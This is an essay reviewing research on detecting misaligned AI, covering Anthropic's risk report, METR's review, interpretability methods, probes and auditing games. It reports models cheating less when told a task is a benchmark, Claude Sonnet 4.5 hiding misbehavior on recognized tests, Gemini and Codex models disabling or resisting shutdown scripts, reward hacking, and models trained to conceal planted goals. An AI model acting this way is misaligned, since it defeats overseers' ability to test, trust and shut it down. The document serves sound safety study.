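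An outside test, which its author calls very tentative, suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which models tend to cheat and added one line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model, cheated in 7% of runs with the line and 34% without it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 53% and 57%. The author chose the change that had looked most revealing in earlier work, and the model may have taken the line as a hint about what the user wanted. Even so, someone who saw only the 7% figure would have badly underestimated how often the model cheats.

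### Ruling misalignment out

A developer who wants to clear a model needs a broader argument than any of these findings can provide. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets one out. It calls "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" very unlikely, on four grounds:

- experience with earlier Anthropic models
- experiments with training processes designed to produce misaligned models
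- an examination of how the company trained the models in question
- the results of the alignment assessment

The report uses interpretability in its alignment assessment, as one kind of evidence among several. Its case does not depend on a detector that no deceptive model could evade, or on a complete account of any model's internals. It treats misalignment that appears only in certain contexts separately, and argues that the expected harm from it is low and that other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Its listed limitations include the possibilities that test awareness is more common than Anthropic believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than expected.

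Behavioral evidence has also changed Anthropic's risk assessment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. The review is fairly brief and relies only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. They base this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and give less weight to safeguards or alignment training. A model that can't do serious harm in secret is fairly safe even if it is deceptive, so this reasoning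 doesn't require showing that the model is honest, but it will weaken as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They are not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

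## Whether success at the task can replace evidence about mechanism

METR's reviewers asked how well Anthropic's methods would detect misalignment. Some interpretability researchers now want to judge most of their own work by performance too. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, explains why the company's interpretability team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now chooses a safety goal, finds a task on current models that can stand in for it, and judges methods by how well they do at the task, whether or not anyone knows why they work.

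### What the pragmatists propose

Google DeepMind's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become much better at recognizing them. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The eventual goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested. Nobody can experiment on those models yet, so suppressing test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 was the stand-in task. Google DeepMind stresses that the researchers did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals.

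Even here, it isn't obvious what counts as success. The vector might also have carried concepts related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused the misbehavior instead of revealing it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises this possibility in a footnote, though the team doubts it happened. Checking would require evidence that the intervention was specific to the intended concept, so the pragmatists still need to know something about what it changed.

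They also recommend trying the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through mathematics problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read its written reasoning, suspected that it couldn't reconcile two instructions, and changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority. Gemini then always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations. But Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

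The team's reasons for the change are mostly practical. Complete reverse-engineering still looks far off, partly because backup components compensate for ablations and partly because sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing. Current models also do things worth studying directly, such as exploiting flaws in their training rewards. Without an outside check on their progress, researchers can easily fool themselves, and the team thinks it did so in its own work on sparse autoencoders.

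### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

In 2024, the team judged its sparse autoencoders largely by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations from a small number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a lower error implied about the features' usefulness. The team therefore compared linear and sparse-autoencoder probes on detecting harmful requests, a task with a clear measure of success.

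Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with different jailbreaks. Some of the test prompts were harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat the text in capital letters. The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features could fit it, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

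The researchers also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. These probes performed worse than probes trained on the original activations, by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder seems to have discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts, and its reconstruction score would not have revealed this loss.

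To make their comparison fair, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose the best method for each of 113 datasets, once with sparse-autoencoder probes among the options and once without. With ample training data, the sparse-autoencoder probes won on only 14 datasets. They gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce or one class was rare.

A sparse autoencoder did help Smith and colleagues in one way, by revealing that only their harmless training prompts contained questions. A probe could therefore have done well by detecting question marks. They corrected this before the comparison, and the correction probably helped the linear probes too. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders may be weak tools for acting on known concepts but are especially good at finding unknown ones. Google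 DeepMind takes much the same view.

Sparse autoencoders can find some unknown concepts without finding all of them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the method on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. A method that misses so many features can still provide useful leads, but its failure to find a concept is not good evidence that the concept is absent.

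### The reply from causal inference

Joshi and colleagues object that the pragmatists depend on the kind of knowledge they claim to do without. Their argument has three premises:

1. Success at a stand-in task supports a conclusion about the real goal only if the evidence rules out internal explanations that would succeed at the task and fail at the goal.
2. Success at the task does not rule these explanations out by itself.
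3. Ruling them out requires identifiability, which means knowing which internal structures the evidence can tell apart.

Evidence can make a conclusion more likely without ruling out every rival explanation, so demanding that it rule them all out is too strict. Google DeepMind's own example of a misleading success is a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new detector responds to deception itself, a 30% chance that it responds only to written admissions, and a 40% chance that it responds to nothing useful. On a benchmark where every deceptive transcript includes an admission, either of the first two kinds of detector would pass 95% of the time, and a useless one 5% of the time. If the detector passes, the chance that it responds to deception itself rises from 30% to 48%, and so does the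 chance that it responds only to written admissions.

Success at one task does not rule out other explanations for that success. For example, truth probes trained on conversations with allies worked in that setting but failed almost completely in conversations with rivals.

The pragmatist would test again under conditions where the rival explanations predict different results. In the lie-detector example, the developer could remove the written admissions from the transcripts. Suppose a detector of deception would still pass 90% of the time, a detector of admissions 10% and a useless one 5%. If the detector passes this test too, the chance that it responds to deception rises to about 90%. The developer can learn this from a held-out test that separates the explanations, without a theory of how the model represents deception.

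But the developer had to think of the admissions explanation before designing the test. If every deceptive transcript was also fictional, a fiction detector would pass both tests, and 90% would be far too high. Identifiability theory can help somewhat. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts and can provably recover sentiment if the pairs vary it separately from topic. A researcher whose pairs don't do this can collect better data before anything fails, but someone still has to notice which concepts change together.

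Their main example of a predictable failure is less persuasive. They argue that sparse-autoencoder probes did poorly on new data because of a lack of identification, meaning that the training data did not determine which features should generalize. But ordinary linear probes have no guarantee of identification either, and they generally did better on the same data. The missing guarantee therefore can't explain the difference, which researchers discovered by testing both kinds of probe.

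The two positions are closer than they appear. Joshi and colleagues accept that stress tests can provide evidence to rule out rival explanations. Google DeepMind warns that researchers who optimize too hard for a proxy task will overfit to its quirks, and advises them to keep asking how the task could diverge from the goal. Causal theory adds most when nobody can run the stress test that would distinguish between the rival explanations.

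### Do published claims go beyond their methods?

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often the wording of interpretability papers goes beyond the evidence. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and placed each claim and its supporting method on the three levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy. A typical mismatch is to call a set of patched components "the circuit". Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) allowed a stronger reading than the method supported, 76 by one level and 23 by two.

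A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, extracted and labeled the claims. Seven models then repeated the labeling with moderate agreement (0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but they may share biases. The coding rules ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". When the researchers treated conventional phrases such as "the circuit" as harmless, the share fell to 47%. They did not sample the papers at random, and they ask readers not to treat the figure as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

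The average rate was lowest in applied papers (35%) and highest in papers on circuit discovery (64%). There were only seven applied papers, but the difference makes sense, because someone who reports how many attacks a probe catches doesn't need to say what the model "encodes".

In a May 2026 paper, *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu checked whether ten papers had a dedicated section listing the assumptions behind their causal conclusions, such as that patching a component doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit. None did, although six discussed some of their assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and only one person coded them.

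They also report that none of the 30 papers in a larger audit had a section on assumptions. This is weak evidence, because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, so they couldn't tell whether the full papers had one. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 abstracts, depending on how strictly one resolves the coders' disagreements, presented a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that link the two.

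Some of the coding also seems harsh. The smaller audit records no falsification test for the paper on GPT-2 small's name circuit, although Wang and colleagues searched for ways to break their own circuit and reported that they found some. Both audits give stronger evidence that the wording is loose than that the results are wrong.

### The case for complete understanding

Some researchers think no collection of tasks can settle the most important safety questions. Barez and colleagues call this position ambitious interpretability and attribute it mainly to Gao (2025). According to their summary, partial understanding can't guarantee that future systems are safe, because ruling out a hidden failure or a deceptive process requires a full account of the model. Supporters also propose to measure progress, by testing whether descriptions of features are accurate enough to simulate the features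 and whether circuits are necessary and sufficient for the behavior they explain. They would start with loose standards and tighten them as methods improve.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post offers a different argument for ambition, that researchers who pursue only plans with foreseeable benefits may miss the biggest discoveries. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team accepts that this might be true, and its members disagree about how much weight to give it. They want some researchers to keep doing curiosity-driven work but think too many already prefer it.

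The main drawback of the ambitious approach is the amount of resources it requires. Barez and colleagues write that fine-grained analysis of the largest models is resource-intensive and sometimes intractable, and that current tools fall far short of the coverage it would need. Researchers still claim to understand only about half of even the tiny group-multiplication networks, which suggests how much work remains. Some teams instead build models that are easier to interpret from the start, for example by training them with sparse weights, but it isn't clear that this will lead to complete understanding either.

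### Auditing with and without internal tools

Any advantage that current interpretability tools give investigators should appear in auditing games, where researchers train a hidden behavior into a model and an investigator tries to discover it. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an early version in which an AI agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many agents. The agent had chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, so these figures don't show which of them helped.

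Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared the tools separately in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to avoid confessing it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Adding a behavioral tool, in which a second model wrote many passages for the target to continue as plain text, raised success the most, to 58.0%. Internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% with some models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, but made almost no difference with models that had learned from example conversations. Steering the target towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%.

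The type of planted model may also affect which tools look useful. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studied models with planted biases in clinical settings and found that auditors using only behavioral tools did much better on models that readily stated their bias (a correlation of 0.79). Success in an auditing game could therefore partly reflect how readily the model states its bias. *Pando* (2026) controlled for this by varying whether models explained their decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were faithful, prompting did at least as well as every internal method. Internal access helped only when a method isolated the features that determined the decision.

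Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used behavior that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B read a short program and misstated the range of its random numbers in 26 of 30 replies. The program's parameters were named "max" and "min", which misleadingly suggested a range. When an automated investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 replies.

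The researchers collected many such experiments and asked a second agent to predict the results. This agent saw the conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated the probability that the change would affect the behavior. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that describe a model's activations in words, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools made its predictions better than they were from reading the conversation alone. This held for both target models in the main test, for predictors from three companies, and after another model spent a night optimizing the instructions for using the tools.

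The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but rarely the causal link between them. The tool that writes free-form descriptions explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues did not allow steering or activation patching, because an agent that could intervene might come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Their result is therefore evidence against reading activations for this purpose, but it does not show how much causal tests on the model's internals would help.

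Both sides can find support in this. The same kinds of tools had helped in games with planted behavior, but success at that stand-in task did not carry over to natural behavior, as Joshi and colleagues would expect. However, a better stand-in task exposed the problem, and it had no identifiability theory behind it.

### Where a stand-in task is available

A stand-in task is most useful where people can eventually observe the failures. The developer of a misuse monitor can collect attacks, count how many the monitor misses, and add new kinds of attack to the test as people discover them. The task then differs from the goal mainly in which inputs it includes, and the developer can correct it with experience. Model editing is similar, since anyone can ask a paraphrased question and see whether the answer is wrong.

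The obvious substitute for mechanistic evidence that a capability was removed is a test of whether it can be restored. As the retraining experiments showed, this test is much better at revealing failed removal than at confirming success, though comparing the model with one that never had the knowledge helps.

Stand-in tasks are weakest for testing the claim that a model never deceives. Researchers can plant deceptive behavior and count how often auditors find it, but a model that is really deceptive may hide it differently. If that model escaped detection, it would look the same as an honest one, so nobody would learn that the stand-in task was bad. Google DeepMind accepts that some problems have only very limited stand-ins, and usually advises waiting until models are capable enough to study. Its example is detecting deception in future models that reason in vectors instead of words. Waiting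 is sensible for a research team, but it doesn't help a developer who has to decide now whether to release a model.

The team also expects to leave part of every model unexplained. It thinks neural networks contain some legible structure that drives the main features of their behavior, and a long tail of messy heuristics. It accepts strategies that ignore or bound the tail. This is reasonable when the task is to suppress test awareness and measure the result. It is much riskier when the claim is that something never happens, because a rare exception could easily be in the part nobody examined.

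Instead of claiming that a model never does something, a developer can sometimes make a weaker claim that can be tested with a good proxy, such as a limit on how often the model misreports ordinary office work. But the weaker claim doesn't cover the high-stakes cases that matter most.
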